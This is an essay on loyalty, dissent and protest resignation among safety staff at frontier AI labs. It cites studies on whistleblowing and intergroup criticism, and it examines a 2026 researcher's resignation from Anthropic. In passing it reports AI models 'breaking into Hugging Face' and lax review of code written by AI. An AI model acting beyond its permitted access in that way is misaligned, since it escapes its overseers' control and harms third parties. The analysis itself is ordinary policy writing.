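Michael Withey and William Cooper (1989) used repeated questionnaires in two studies to find out what leads dissatisfied employees to choose exit, voice, loyalty or neglect. Employees who scored high on loyalty seemed to be passively waiting more than supporting the organisation. This four-response scheme defines loyalty as patient waiting, so the finding is weak evidence about attachment in Hirschman's sense. But it suggests that employees a manager considers loyal may be doing nothing to fix problems.

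In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) ran five studies with paid online workers to test more directly whether loyalty discourages people from reporting wrongdoing. Fairness requires treating everyone alike, while loyalty means favouring one's own group, so they conflict when a friend does something wrong.

In the first study, 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offences, which ranged from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average rating was 5.3 if the offender was a stranger and 4.3 if it was a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

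The next two studies were experiments. Half the participants wrote short essays on why being just matters more than being loyal, and the other half argued the opposite.

| Study | Participants | Willingness to report after writing for fairness | After writing for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay experiment | 142 | 4.98 | 4.47 |
| Second essay experiment | 151 | 4.67 | 4.30 |
| Reporting another worker | 157 | 4.36 | 3.72 |

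The last row comes from a study of something closer to real behaviour. Participants wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among online workers. They then saw sloppy work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could say that this person had broken the rules and recommend barring them from future studies.

The remaining study asked 135 people to remember finding out that someone they knew had done wrong. Among those asked to recall a time they reported the person, 72% gave reasons involving fairness. Among those asked to recall a time they didn't, 5% gave reasons involving fairness and 49% gave reasons involving loyalty.

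None of the essay experiments included a group that wrote about a neutral topic, so they can't show whether thinking about loyalty discouraged people from reporting or thinking about fairness encouraged them. The offenders were also individuals, and most had clearly done something wrong, whereas a researcher who thinks her lab tests its models too briefly is criticizing her employer for something that may not be clearly wrong.

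The most useful result for a lab is that the essays in the first two experiments made a clear difference when the offender was a friend or relative and almost none when the offender was a stranger. A researcher who criticises her company's testing schedule also criticises whoever wrote it, and that may be someone she eats lunch with every day. Loyalty of this kind should restrain her most when she would have to criticise the work of people she knows well.

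### When loyalty makes people dissent

The psychologist Dominic Packer thought that strongly attached members would sometimes be the most likely to object. His normative conflict model, set out in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), distinguishes dissent, where members challenge a norm because they want the group to change it, from disengagement, where they just drift away. Strongly attached members usually conform, but the model predicts that they will dissent when a norm conflicts with another standard they care about, especially if they think the norm harms the group.

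Packer's later experiments supported the prediction. Strongly attached members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. *Loyal rebels* applied the model to employees who break their organisation's rules with good intentions. The model predicts that identifying with an employer leads to this behaviour only when employees see a conflict with the rules.

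The timing of the decision may matter too. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* argued that committed members want to keep the group stable now and also want to improve it in the long run. In two experiments, some participants were encouraged to think more abstractly, which tends to bring long-term goals to mind. Among them, strongly attached members were more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones. A researcher in launch week is thinking about deadlines and tired colleagues, so she may be less likely to object then than a month later, when the model is already public.

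The findings on silence and dissent are consistent if loyalty has different effects at different stages. Packer's model starts when a member concludes that the group is harming itself. Loyalty may delay that conclusion, as Hirschman thought a high entry price would, but once she has reached it, loyalty gives her a reason to act.

A lab can benefit from taking risks with the rest of the world. If an employee thinks fast releases are good for the company but dangerous for everyone else, loyalty to the company gives her no reason to object. Loyalty would give her a reason only if she were loyal to something the releases damage, such as the lab's stated mission.

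Even when dissent comes from loyalty, managers may not see it that way. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) notes that groups often treat members who challenge their norms as traitors, or assume that they no longer care. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their protest to the company's own oversight bodies, as people who still hoped to improve the company might. OpenAI nevertheless accused them of misconduct.

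### People who stop speaking before they quit

In Hirschman's account, a loyal member complains most just before she leaves. But in *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) found that, among 499 managers in the restaurant industry, those who intended to leave made fewer suggestions for improvement to their superiors. Emotional commitment to the company did not predict how much managers spoke up. Abusive bosses seemed to make managers speak up less by making them want to leave.

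These are correlations, so some managers may have wanted to leave because nobody listened to them. Managers who intend to quit may also not do so, and suggesting how to run a restaurant is very different from disputing a catastrophic risk. Restaurant managers may not feel that their employer has a mission worth fighting for. Still, the part of Hirschman's theory that the study tested most directly was whether attachment leads people to speak, and it found no sign that it does.

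If lab staff behave similarly, managers could easily misread them. A researcher who has objected at every release meeting for a year and then stops may have changed her mind, or she may have started interviewing elsewhere. The staff letter of November 2023 shows that people who are ready to leave can also protest loudly, but those employees were using the threat to get something they wanted, whereas someone who has given up on the lab has nothing to bargain for.

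### Four objects of loyalty

Safety-minded staff can be loyal to their close colleagues, the company, its stated mission and the wider AI safety community, which includes researchers at other labs, universities and non-profits. Loyalty to colleagues is easy to confuse with loyalty to the company, as is loyalty to the mission. But OpenAI's charter states that the company's primary duty is to humanity, and it commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. An employee who takes the charter seriously could think that loyalty to the mission requires her to oppose the company.

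Suppose a researcher discovers that a safety test her team designed misses a dangerous behaviour. Her lab has released a model partly because it passed the test, and other labs have copied the test. She can say nothing, report the flaw to her managers or publish it. The table gives invented scores for how much each choice would help or harm the things she cares about, compared with saying nothing.

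| Object of loyalty | Report it internally | Publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Close colleagues, who lose credibility | −1 | −4 |
| The company, which can fix the test quietly or suffer bad publicity | +1 | −3 |
| The mission, which needs the test to work | +4 | +6 |
| The AI safety community, which relies on the same test | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +1 |

If she cares equally about all four, she reports the flaw internally. If her managers then refuse to act, she publishes, because publishing scores +1 and dropping the matter scores 0. But if she cares twice as much about her colleagues, publishing scores −3 and she keeps quiet, while if she cares twice as much about the mission instead, publishing scores +7.

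An employee could reasonably be called more loyal whether she is more committed to her team or to the mission, although one kind of loyalty makes her speak in public and the other silences her. Survey questions about commitment to "the organisation" combine the two, which may be one reason why Burris and colleagues found no effect of commitment.

Attachment to the AI safety community can also encourage a researcher to speak publicly or discourage her from doing so. Members may admire her for publishing an embarrassing result, but many of them depend on lab staff for jobs, access to models and news of upcoming developments. Some of her friends in the community may work on the team she would embarrass.

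Waytz and colleagues suggest encouraging people to report wrongdoing by presenting reporting as a "larger loyalty" to society, a phrase they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Frontier labs already make much the same appeal when they tell employees that they are working for humanity. But the appeal won't make employees criticise the company if they believe that whatever harms the company also harms humanity.

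### The argument from being the responsible lab

Employees often have respectable reasons for believing that even accurate public criticism of their lab makes the world more dangerous. They reason that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever their lab does, and that their own lab is more careful than the others. Public criticism, they think, would lose it customers, recruits or political goodwill, which would help a less careful competitor. Anthropic has used the first two premises to justify building frontier models at all, so many of its staff will have accepted them before they joined.

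Employees of several labs can each believe that their own lab is the most careful, but at most one lab is. Staff at the others are keeping quiet to protect a company that they ought to want a competitor to beat. They would also find it hard to check which lab is the most careful. An employee knows her own lab's precautions in detail, including unannounced ones, but she knows competitors mainly from their published policies and their accidents. Her lab would therefore tend to look better to her even if they were all equally careful.

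A lab can also be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough. Pressure from its own employees may help keep it careful, and if they hold back criticism because it is the responsible one, it may become less careful.

The argument depends heavily on what criticism achieves. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if her lab is the first to build superhuman AI and a 15% chance if a competitor is, and that each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 12.5%. Suppose also that public criticism would cut her lab's chance of being first to 48%. If it did nothing else, the overall risk would rise to 12.6%, and she would be right to keep quiet. If it also made her lab slightly more careful, so that the risk from her lab fell from 10% to 9.5%, the overall risk would fall to about 12.4%.

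In this example, criticism is worthwhile if it brings the risk from her own lab below about 9.8%. If she thought the competitor carried a 40% risk, criticism would have to bring her lab's risk below 8.75%. The more an employee trusts her own lab compared with the others, the more her criticism has to reduce that lab's risk to seem worthwhile. It therefore matters whether her trust rests on good evidence or on the fact that she works there.

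I don't think this reply defeats the argument. An employee with strong evidence that a competitor is reckless, and little hope that criticism would improve her own lab, should probably keep quiet in public. But the argument gives her no reason to keep quiet inside the lab, where an objection can make it more careful without driving away customers.

### What is lost when only outsiders criticise

Labs receive plenty of criticism from people who have never worked at one. The public might take the same points more seriously from an insider.

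Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which a speaker, described as either Australian or foreign, praised or criticised Australia. Participants tolerated criticism from another Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to criticism of students. A further experiment indicated that people see criticism from insiders as more legitimate and more constructive.

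The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) describes a study by Hornsey in which a speaker called Australians racist and uncultured. Half of respondents strongly disagreed when they thought the speaker was English, but only 5% did when they thought the speaker was Australian. Foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for years fared no better than other foreigners.

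So outside experts may not be able to make up for insiders' silence, however much they know about AI. An engineer who hears from Nate Soares that the labs are reckless can tell himself that Soares has always wanted them to stop. He would find it harder to dismiss the same opinion from a colleague who helped train the model. If that colleague says nothing, the engineer hears the criticism only from people whose motives he distrusts.

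But insiders seem to lose some of this advantage when they speak in public. In *Keeping it to Ourselves* (2005), insiders got a better reception than outsiders in private, but not in front of a large public audience. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that group members thought less of an insider who criticised the group in front of outsiders, and believed that this did more damage. But in one of its experiments, the most strongly attached members agreed with the criticism just as much when outsiders were listening, and felt friendlier towards the critic. A researcher who goes public might therefore annoy her moderately committed colleagues more than the most committed ones.

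Those experiments measured how members of the criticised group reacted. Legislators and journalists are bystanders, and insiders may have a particular advantage with them. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, argued that most of the earlier experiments had been too small, and ran a larger, preregistered one. People again reacted worse to criticism from outsiders, in both actions and words, and the effect was larger among bystanders than among members of the criticised group. If this applies to AI, public silence by insiders leaves officials with outside critics, whom they are inclined to discount.

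People can dislike a critic and still act on the criticism. Anna Rabinovich and Thomas Morton reported in 2015 that people were more likely to intend to behave in greener ways when the criticism came from outsiders than from insiders, apparently because they worried about how their group looked. A lab's managers might similarly resent an outside campaign and still change a policy because of it.

### Civil servants with conflicting loyalties

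American civil servants faced a similar conflict of loyalties during Donald Trump's first term. *Walking the moral tightrope* (2023), by the sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan, draws on 127 interviews with current and former officials in middle and senior posts. Kucinskas and Zylan conducted the interviews in three rounds between March 2017 and March 2020, and sought out people in the most contentious agencies.

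Most of the officials were alarmed by what the administration might do to the government and the public, but most tried to comply. They worried about becoming complicit but seemed to worry more about breaking the norms of loyalty to their agency, its mission and the government. Some delayed or quietly weakened policies they objected to. They preferred to think of this as the ordinary adjustment that officials make to new leaders, and few called it resistance.

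Kucinskas and Zylan's *Civil servant exodus* describes a "loyalty trap" in which officials felt caught between their superiors' orders and their other professional and ethical duties. About 80% said that their own values, the standards of their job and their leaders' expectations did not match. More than a quarter eventually left the government.

Leaders can also change what loyalty means. In *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Kucinskas describes a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency who questioned her superiors' requests on ethical grounds. They took away some of her powers and had somebody else sign the papers. "Loyalty is not to question," she concluded. She had seen honest advice as part of serving the agency, but its leaders took her questions as opposition. A lab's executives could do the same by treating doubts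 about a release as a lack of commitment to the mission.

Some of the silence had causes other than loyalty. One manager in international affairs stopped arguing about human rights because she had never seen anyone change her boss's mind, and because those who tried ended up on his list of enemies. People may also prefer to tell interviewers that they stayed silent out of duty rather than fear.

Other things being equal, loyalty should hold lab employees back less than it held back the officials. Civil servants promise to serve whichever government the voters elect, so carrying out policies they dislike is part of their professional ethics. Employees of an AI company have no comparable duty to defer to its chief executive, whom nobody elected, and they don't have to appear politically neutral.

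A strong mission may also make people more willing to leave. Kucinskas and Zylan cite the sociologist Elizabeth Hoffman, who compared a food distributor owned by its workers with a conventional company. The cooperative's workers were more loyal to the company and to each other, yet they were more likely to mention leaving when they had a grievance. Hoffman concluded that their greater zeal for the cooperative's mission made them more likely to consider leaving when they felt frustrated or betrayed. Safety-minded staff who joined a lab because of its mission could react the same way.

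The officials who dissented openly tended to have supportive colleagues, mentors outside work, and involvement in local groups and charities unconnected to their agency. So loyalty to close colleagues does not always keep people quiet, because a team that shares a worry can make it easier for a member to voice it. A researcher whose friends, housemates and partner all work at AI labs may also have supportive colleagues, but she has fewer people to turn to if her colleagues disapprove of her speaking out.

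## Leaving in order to speak

An employee who leaves her lab can go quietly or tell the public why. Sometimes she can speak in public only by leaving. At other times she could speak without resigning, but leaves because she expects people to take a warning more seriously from someone who has given up her job to make it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic was the most widely read of 2026, probably had some freedom to speak without resigning.

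### When no other public voice is left

Noisy exit becomes the only remaining form of public voice under three fairly strict conditions. First, internal voice must have failed, so that the employee needs an outside audience. Second, her employer must forbid her to address that audience, or be willing to dismiss her for doing so. Third, leaving must not also prevent her from speaking, as it would if she had to sign a non-disparagement clause to keep her shares.

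Once internal voice has failed, her options depend on when she is free to speak.

| Can she speak publicly while employed? | Can she speak publicly after leaving? | Public voice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She can speak whether she stays or leaves |
| Yes | No | She has to stay |
| No | Yes | Noisy exit |
| No | No | Anonymous speech only |

Before May 2024, an OpenAI employee who would have been dismissed for speaking was in the last row, unless she was willing to risk her vested equity as Daniel Kokotajlo did. When OpenAI dropped the threat to her equity, she moved up to the noisy exit row. Reforming exit contracts can therefore lead to more public resignations even if nobody has become more worried about AI.

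The answer also depends on what she wants to say. An Anthropic employee in September 2026 could say that AI might kill everyone and apparently keep her job. She could not publish the test results of an unreleased model, even after resigning, because her promise of confidentiality would still bind her. Noisy exit is most useful for statements that reveal no secrets but that a company is unlikely to tolerate from its own staff, such as "My employer is acting irresponsibly and you should not work here."

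An employee who expects her company to dismiss her for criticizing it in public could speak anyway and wait to be dismissed. She might be wrong and keep her job, and if she is right, she would be out of the job either way. But resigning lets her choose when she leaves and give her reason before the company can give a different one. She may also think it wrong to attack an employer while taking its money.

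### Harm that people cannot escape by leaving

In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman pointed out that some organisations affect people whether or not they belong to them. An official who resigns over a disastrous foreign policy still lives in the country that carries it out, and a parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people the state school educated badly. By contrast, a driver who switches to another make of car no longer has to worry about the old one's brakes.

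Hirschman argued that in such cases nobody can leave completely. A member chooses between using voice from inside and from outside, so it makes sense to resign in protest and then fight the organisation. A customer has no comparable reason to campaign against a toothpaste she has stopped buying.

Catastrophic risk from AI is an extreme example. Suppose a researcher thinks her lab's policy does her 10 units of harm through the danger it creates, plus 1 unit of discomfort from taking part. If she leaves quietly, she escapes only the discomfort, so she gains very little unless she has a better job to go to.

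The same reasoning can keep her in the job, because if her departure would make the lab more dangerous, she would suffer from that too. Harm she can't escape gives her a reason to stay while she has influence and to keep speaking after she leaves. It gives her hardly any reason to leave quietly. People still do, perhaps because they want a clean conscience or a private life more than they want to campaign.

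### Why giving something up makes a warning more credible

Anyone can post an alarming statement about AI, so readers have to guess whether the writer believes it. Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that people who don't mean what they say wouldn't make.

Suppose 100 researchers would publish a warning about their lab if it cost them nothing. Fifty believe the warning, and the other 50 want attention, which is worth $100,000 to each of them. A reader who sees one of these warnings has a 50% chance of it being sincere. Now suppose that publishing means giving up $1 million of equity. None of the attention-seekers will publish at that price. If 10 of the sincere researchers still do, the reader sees far fewer warnings but can trust that all of them are sincere. Forty of the 90 researchers who stay silent also believe the warning, so she should not take their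 silence to mean they are content.

Some people suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, meant to make a lab's products seem powerful. Giving up shares before speaking is particularly useful against this suspicion, because someone who wanted to profit from a rise in their value would have kept them.

A researcher who makes a sacrifice by resigning in protest shows that she is sincere, but she may still be wrong about AI. People who are certain of a mistaken belief will give up a great deal for it. Readers also need to know what she will do next, because a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a rival on a bigger salary may have given up nothing.

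An employee who speaks without resigning also takes a risk, but a smaller one, because she may keep her job and her unvested equity. Someone who resigns is certain to lose both, so readers have more reason to believe she means what she says.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He said he was leaving the industry.

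He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no competitor would be as responsible. He asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he didn't claim it was fake. He also didn't think private companies should make this decision alone.

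Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If his grant vested evenly over four years, which is common, he would have received an eighth of it by staying two more months. Few people who meant to leave anyway would give that up, so the timing suggests urgency.

However, he still held equity in OpenAI, so he might have stood to gain from damage to its main competitor. But he attacked OpenAI at least as harshly, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of both companies.

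His resignation doesn't clearly meet the conditions for noisy exit as a last resort. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, such as skipped steps in the oversight of models, and was not reporting a particular decision that managers had refused to change. Internal voice was still hopeless from the start in one sense, even if nobody at Anthropic had treated him badly, because he wanted an end to the race and no single lab could end it.

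Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and by 13 September paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Views on X include people who scroll past a post or see it twice, so the posts had fewer readers than views. The *Wall Street Journal* also covered the resignation the same day, which suggests that he had spoken to a reporter beforehand. Someone who resigned without planning might get much less attention.

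Politicians responded quickly. Deutscher's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Within days, three senators who had disagreed about AI joined the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

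Anthropic did not immediately comment. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, saying that the risks required "even more prudence" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Two of his main rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Amodei also said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but paddo notes that Amodei published a plan to keep building.

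The executives' tone was already changing before Coxon resigned. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary steps to slow development, as well as binding rules. The summer's hacking incidents had also frightened people at both companies. Coxon probably affected the timing of the change, and he made it harder for Amodei to say nothing.

Amodei's response also shows a weakness of noisy exit. In the bargaining model, public criticism works if ignoring it would do the company extra damage. A chief executive can avoid much of that damage by agreeing with the critic, which is far easier than changing what the company does.

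Coxon went on to appear on national television on 13 September (ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026)) and to testify on 5 October before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026) reports that he testified voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would probably lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. He added that most of the companies' new code now comes from AI, and that their employees have become lax about reviewing it.

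That last claim was more specific than anything in his original complaint, and the companies' representatives were there to hear it. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to the Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), representatives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta stressed their commitment to safety but could not put a number on the worst-case risk.

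One of the bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). This could make up for some of the equity that employees give up when they leave. It would also weaken the signal, since a company could say that its critic was after the money. It would not have helped Coxon, who was describing a danger rather than a violation.

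The federal government did much less than the attention might suggest. Izaguirre (2026) noted in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that by the time Coxon testified, President Donald Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and signed an agreement that largely lets the companies police themselves.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be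 more worried.

There is no public report that Anthropic punished Hubinger. Punishing him would have been awkward, since Amodei said within days that he mostly agreed with Coxon too. A company can take away someone's influence without outsiders noticing, so the lack of news is weak evidence that he suffered no harm.

Hubinger's post shows that an Anthropic employee did not have to resign to say that AI might cause human extinction. But Coxon called the company irresponsible, while Hubinger described it as conscientious but facing an unsolved problem. Nobody has tested whether Hubinger could have called it irresponsible and kept his job.

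They also had different amounts of influence to lose. Coxon could not have had much at Anthropic after four months. Hubinger helps decide what research the company does on the problem that worries him most, and he would lose that role by leaving. If other employees also weigh the influence they would lose, junior staff will tend to resign publicly and senior staff will tend to stay, although the public would learn more from a senior person's resignation.

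Coxon's exit also seems to have prompted others to use voice. Hubinger and Marks were both responding to him, and might not have written that week if he had stayed. Departures also set off protest in East Germany in 1989, but they can leave an organisation with fewer critics. Both effects could occur at Anthropic, with several colleagues speaking up in the first week and fewer people objecting in meetings a year later.

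### Two resignations in February 2026

Earlier departures had attracted much less attention. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". He described AI as one of several connected crises and said he had constantly felt pressure to "set aside what matters most". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

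In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the *New York Times*. She objected to OpenAI putting advertisements in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it to an unprecedented degree. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon those promises eventually, because it was building a business with strong incentives to break its own rules.

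Both exits were noisy, but outsiders learned far more from Hitzig's. She named a decision, explained how it could go wrong and made a prediction that anyone can check. She could do this without revealing secrets because OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself. Readers of Sharma's letter learn that someone who worked on safety at Anthropic was deeply troubled, but not what the company should have done differently. He also gave up the chance to answer questions about the letter by planning to disappear.

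Coxon's posts fell somewhere between the two. He named no model or decision, but he made a definite accusation against two companies and then defended it.

### What a leaver loses

What a former employee knows about a lab soon goes out of date. If a quarter of it becomes obsolete every three months, less than a third is still current after a year. Coxon had left OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so his description of attitudes there predated the company's most alarming accident. Kokotajlo, who told the New York council that OpenAI had taken days to discover the breach, had resigned more than two years before it happened. He could be right, but he had to rely on published reports or on people who still worked there.

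Resigning doesn't release an employee from her promise to keep the company's secrets, but it may make her more willing to talk about events inside the company. While he worked at Google DeepMind, Turner publicly called Google's Pentagon contract shameful. After he left, he also said that he had sent the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google had signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. These details are much more useful to a legislator than his earlier criticism.

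She also loses all her influence inside the lab, whereas an employee who speaks publicly and stays may keep some of it. The effectiveness trap makes people reluctant to give up this influence. In the earlier invented example of the break-even rule, a researcher's inside influence was worth 0.3, and a successful public campaign would be worth 10. If she stays and criticises the company, she has a 1% chance of success and loses half her influence. For leaving to be better than keeping quiet, she needs more than a 3% chance of success, so the attention her resignation attracts has to make her criticism more than three times as likely to succeed.

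If she had almost no influence, say 0.03, a chance of just over 0.3% would be enough. But she would also lose very little by speaking and staying, so she should resign only if that gives her a better chance than speaking while staying does.

Her resignation also has drawbacks for other people. Her former colleagues have one fewer ally in meetings, and managers may become more guarded with those who remain. If executives come to expect safety researchers to resign and denounce them, they may tell those researchers less or hire fewer of them. Neel Nanda thought earlier resignations at OpenAI had already damaged the standing of safety staff in general.

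### Moving to another lab

Many safety-minded staff who leave a lab join a competitor, where they keep their knowledge current and may have more influence. But their old lab loses internal critics, and the public usually gets no warning.

Suppose that executives at each of two labs take an objection seriously only if at least six researchers raise it, and that each lab has eight worried researchers. Four then move from the second lab to the first because the first has a better reputation for safety. The first lab now has twelve, six more than it needs. The second has four, so its executives can ignore them. The industry employs as many worried researchers as before, but executives at only one lab have to listen to them. The move might still be worthwhile if it brought the first lab up to six, or if the second lab were unlikely to build anything dangerous.

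A researcher who changes labs is also poorly placed to criticise the one she left. She may still own shares in it, and her new employer may not want a public quarrel. If she does speak, readers can dismiss her warning as an attack on a competitor. Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic attracted hardly any attention. He became well known only when he left the industry, which removed the suspicion that he was promoting a new employer.

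### Resignation in protest in government and the armed forces

Senior American officials have seldom resigned in open protest. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck examined twentieth-century officials who strongly disagreed with government policy. Most kept silent out of loyalty to the team or concern for their careers, and those who left usually gave a harmless reason, such as health or family. The few who protested publicly suffered for it. Weisband and Franck concluded that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy" (quoted in Davis, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*).

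Weisband and Franck thought Britain handled this better, and wanted the American public to make protest easier by respecting people who resigned on principle and considering what they said. Davis, a law professor writing after Trump's first travel ban in 2017, was more pessimistic, concluding that an official who hopes to return to high office in Washington should disagree in private or leave quietly.

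Lab researchers have less to fear from ostracism than government officials do, because they can move to a university or a non-profit. An official who offends the leaders of both parties has no other government to work for. Within a month of resigning, Coxon had appeared on national television and testified before a city council. Those opportunities came from the resignation's fame, however, and most people who leave a lab in protest will not become famous.

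The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) opposes resigning in protest, at least for military officers. He argues in *Resign in Protest?* that its supporters exaggerate the benefits and understate the harms. Officers can already give their advice through the chain of command. He thinks that if civilian leaders reject that advice, the country is very unlikely to gain from a senior officer provoking a crisis to publicize the disagreement.

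Much of this rests on officers' duty to defer to elected leaders, and lab employees have no such duty towards a chief executive. Feaver's point about advice applies better to labs, since an employee whose managers still listen to her should be slow to give up being heard. But his point assumes that managers listen, and Coxon's complaint was about a race that his managers could not stop alone.

Some military writers disagree with Feaver. In The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice*, Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College accepts that officers should not resign over ordinary policy disputes, but makes an exception for threats to the foundations of the military, such as Trump's 2019 pardons of soldiers accused or convicted of war crimes. She writes that in the previous twenty years no serving general or admiral had resigned on principle, as opposed to retiring early.

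Chiu also thinks that leaving is not enough unless the officer explains why. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold retired in 2002 and cited family reasons. Four years later, when the war in Iraq had been going on for three years, he said he regretted not having spoken publicly against the invasion. His silence did him no harm at the time, but his objection reached the public too late to affect the decision to invade. Major General John Batiste, by contrast, turned down a promotion in 2005 and asked to retire, citing his opposition to the government's policy in Iraq.

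### Refusing the work and staying

Coxon's resignation set off an argument online among people in the AI safety community about whether resigning was the best form of protest. One proposal was that employees should stay in their jobs, openly refuse work they consider harmful, and let the company decide how to respond. In the strongest version, they would refuse all work until the lab stopped its training runs.

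Supporters of refusal argued that an employee's dismissal would make a better news story than her resignation. "They fired her because she would not help build it" is easy to understand and makes the company look bad. Colleagues who saw her dismissed would trust their managers less. If the company backed down, her colleagues would learn that they could refuse too. As long as she kept her post, the company could not give it to someone with fewer scruples.

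Critics replied that the company probably wouldn't fire her. Labs have plenty of money, so managers could give her a job with no influence and wait. If she later made a mistake, they could dismiss her for that, and the public would hear about the mistake. If she resigns, she can choose when to leave and what reason to give.

The critics' case is strong when only one person refuses. Suppose she costs the company $2 million a year, firing her would do $10 million of damage through bad publicity and lost recruits, and giving in would cost $50 million. The company does best to pay her to do nothing, since even four years of that costs only $8 million. If thirty people refuse together, keeping them idle costs $60 million a year, so the company has to give in or fire them all. It will give in if firing them all would do more than $50 million of damage.

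The dismissals at OpenAI a few weeks later gave the critics some support. The company said it had fired the three safety researchers for misconduct involving information, and much of the coverage concerned whether that was true. None of them had been refusing to work, so the dismissals did not test the proposal. But they show how hard it is for fired employees to control how their firing is explained.

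Refusal is also harder to observe than resignation. An employee who says she is refusing only the harmful parts of her job may gradually accept more of them, and neither the public nor her friends can tell. Safety staff would find refusal especially difficult, because managers rarely ask them to do something obviously wrong. A researcher may believe that her respectable safety test mainly helps the lab release models faster, but she would struggle to explain that to a journalist.

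Still, some people can successfully refuse particular tasks. One participant joined OpenAI determined not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable, and had managed to avoid it. This person had an established reputation and a relaxed manager, and thought the experience unusual. A new employee might not be able to do the same.

Sally Yates, the acting attorney general in January 2017, combined refusal with public voice when she told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's travel ban, in a memo that became public. Trump fired her. Davis thinks she must have expected this, and observes that her memo was the act of an officeholder, whereas a statement after resigning would have come from a private citizen. Her refusal also had an immediate, though brief, practical effect because she had the authority to give the order, and most lab researchers have no comparable authority.

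### What insiders achieve when democracies decline

Research on democratic backsliding, in which elected governments weaken the institutions that restrain them, offers some evidence on refusal. Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling (2024) studied when institutions a government depends on, such as the courts and the armed forces, turn against the backsliding. They compared outside campaigns' efforts to win over insiders with the insiders' own actions.

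Insiders who refused to cooperate succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 33% for those who protested verbally. Protest of some kind was still the most common tactic, at 57% of the 293 that Pinckney and Trilling recorded. They concluded that insiders achieve very little by only speaking out, and do better when they use their position to obstruct the government directly.

Outside campaigns did best when their main strategy was quiet outreach to insiders, with institutions shifting towards democracy about 39% of the time. When the main strategy was protest and pressure, institutions shifted less often than when there was no campaign. This may be because campaigners turn to protest in the most difficult cases, rather than because protest puts insiders off.

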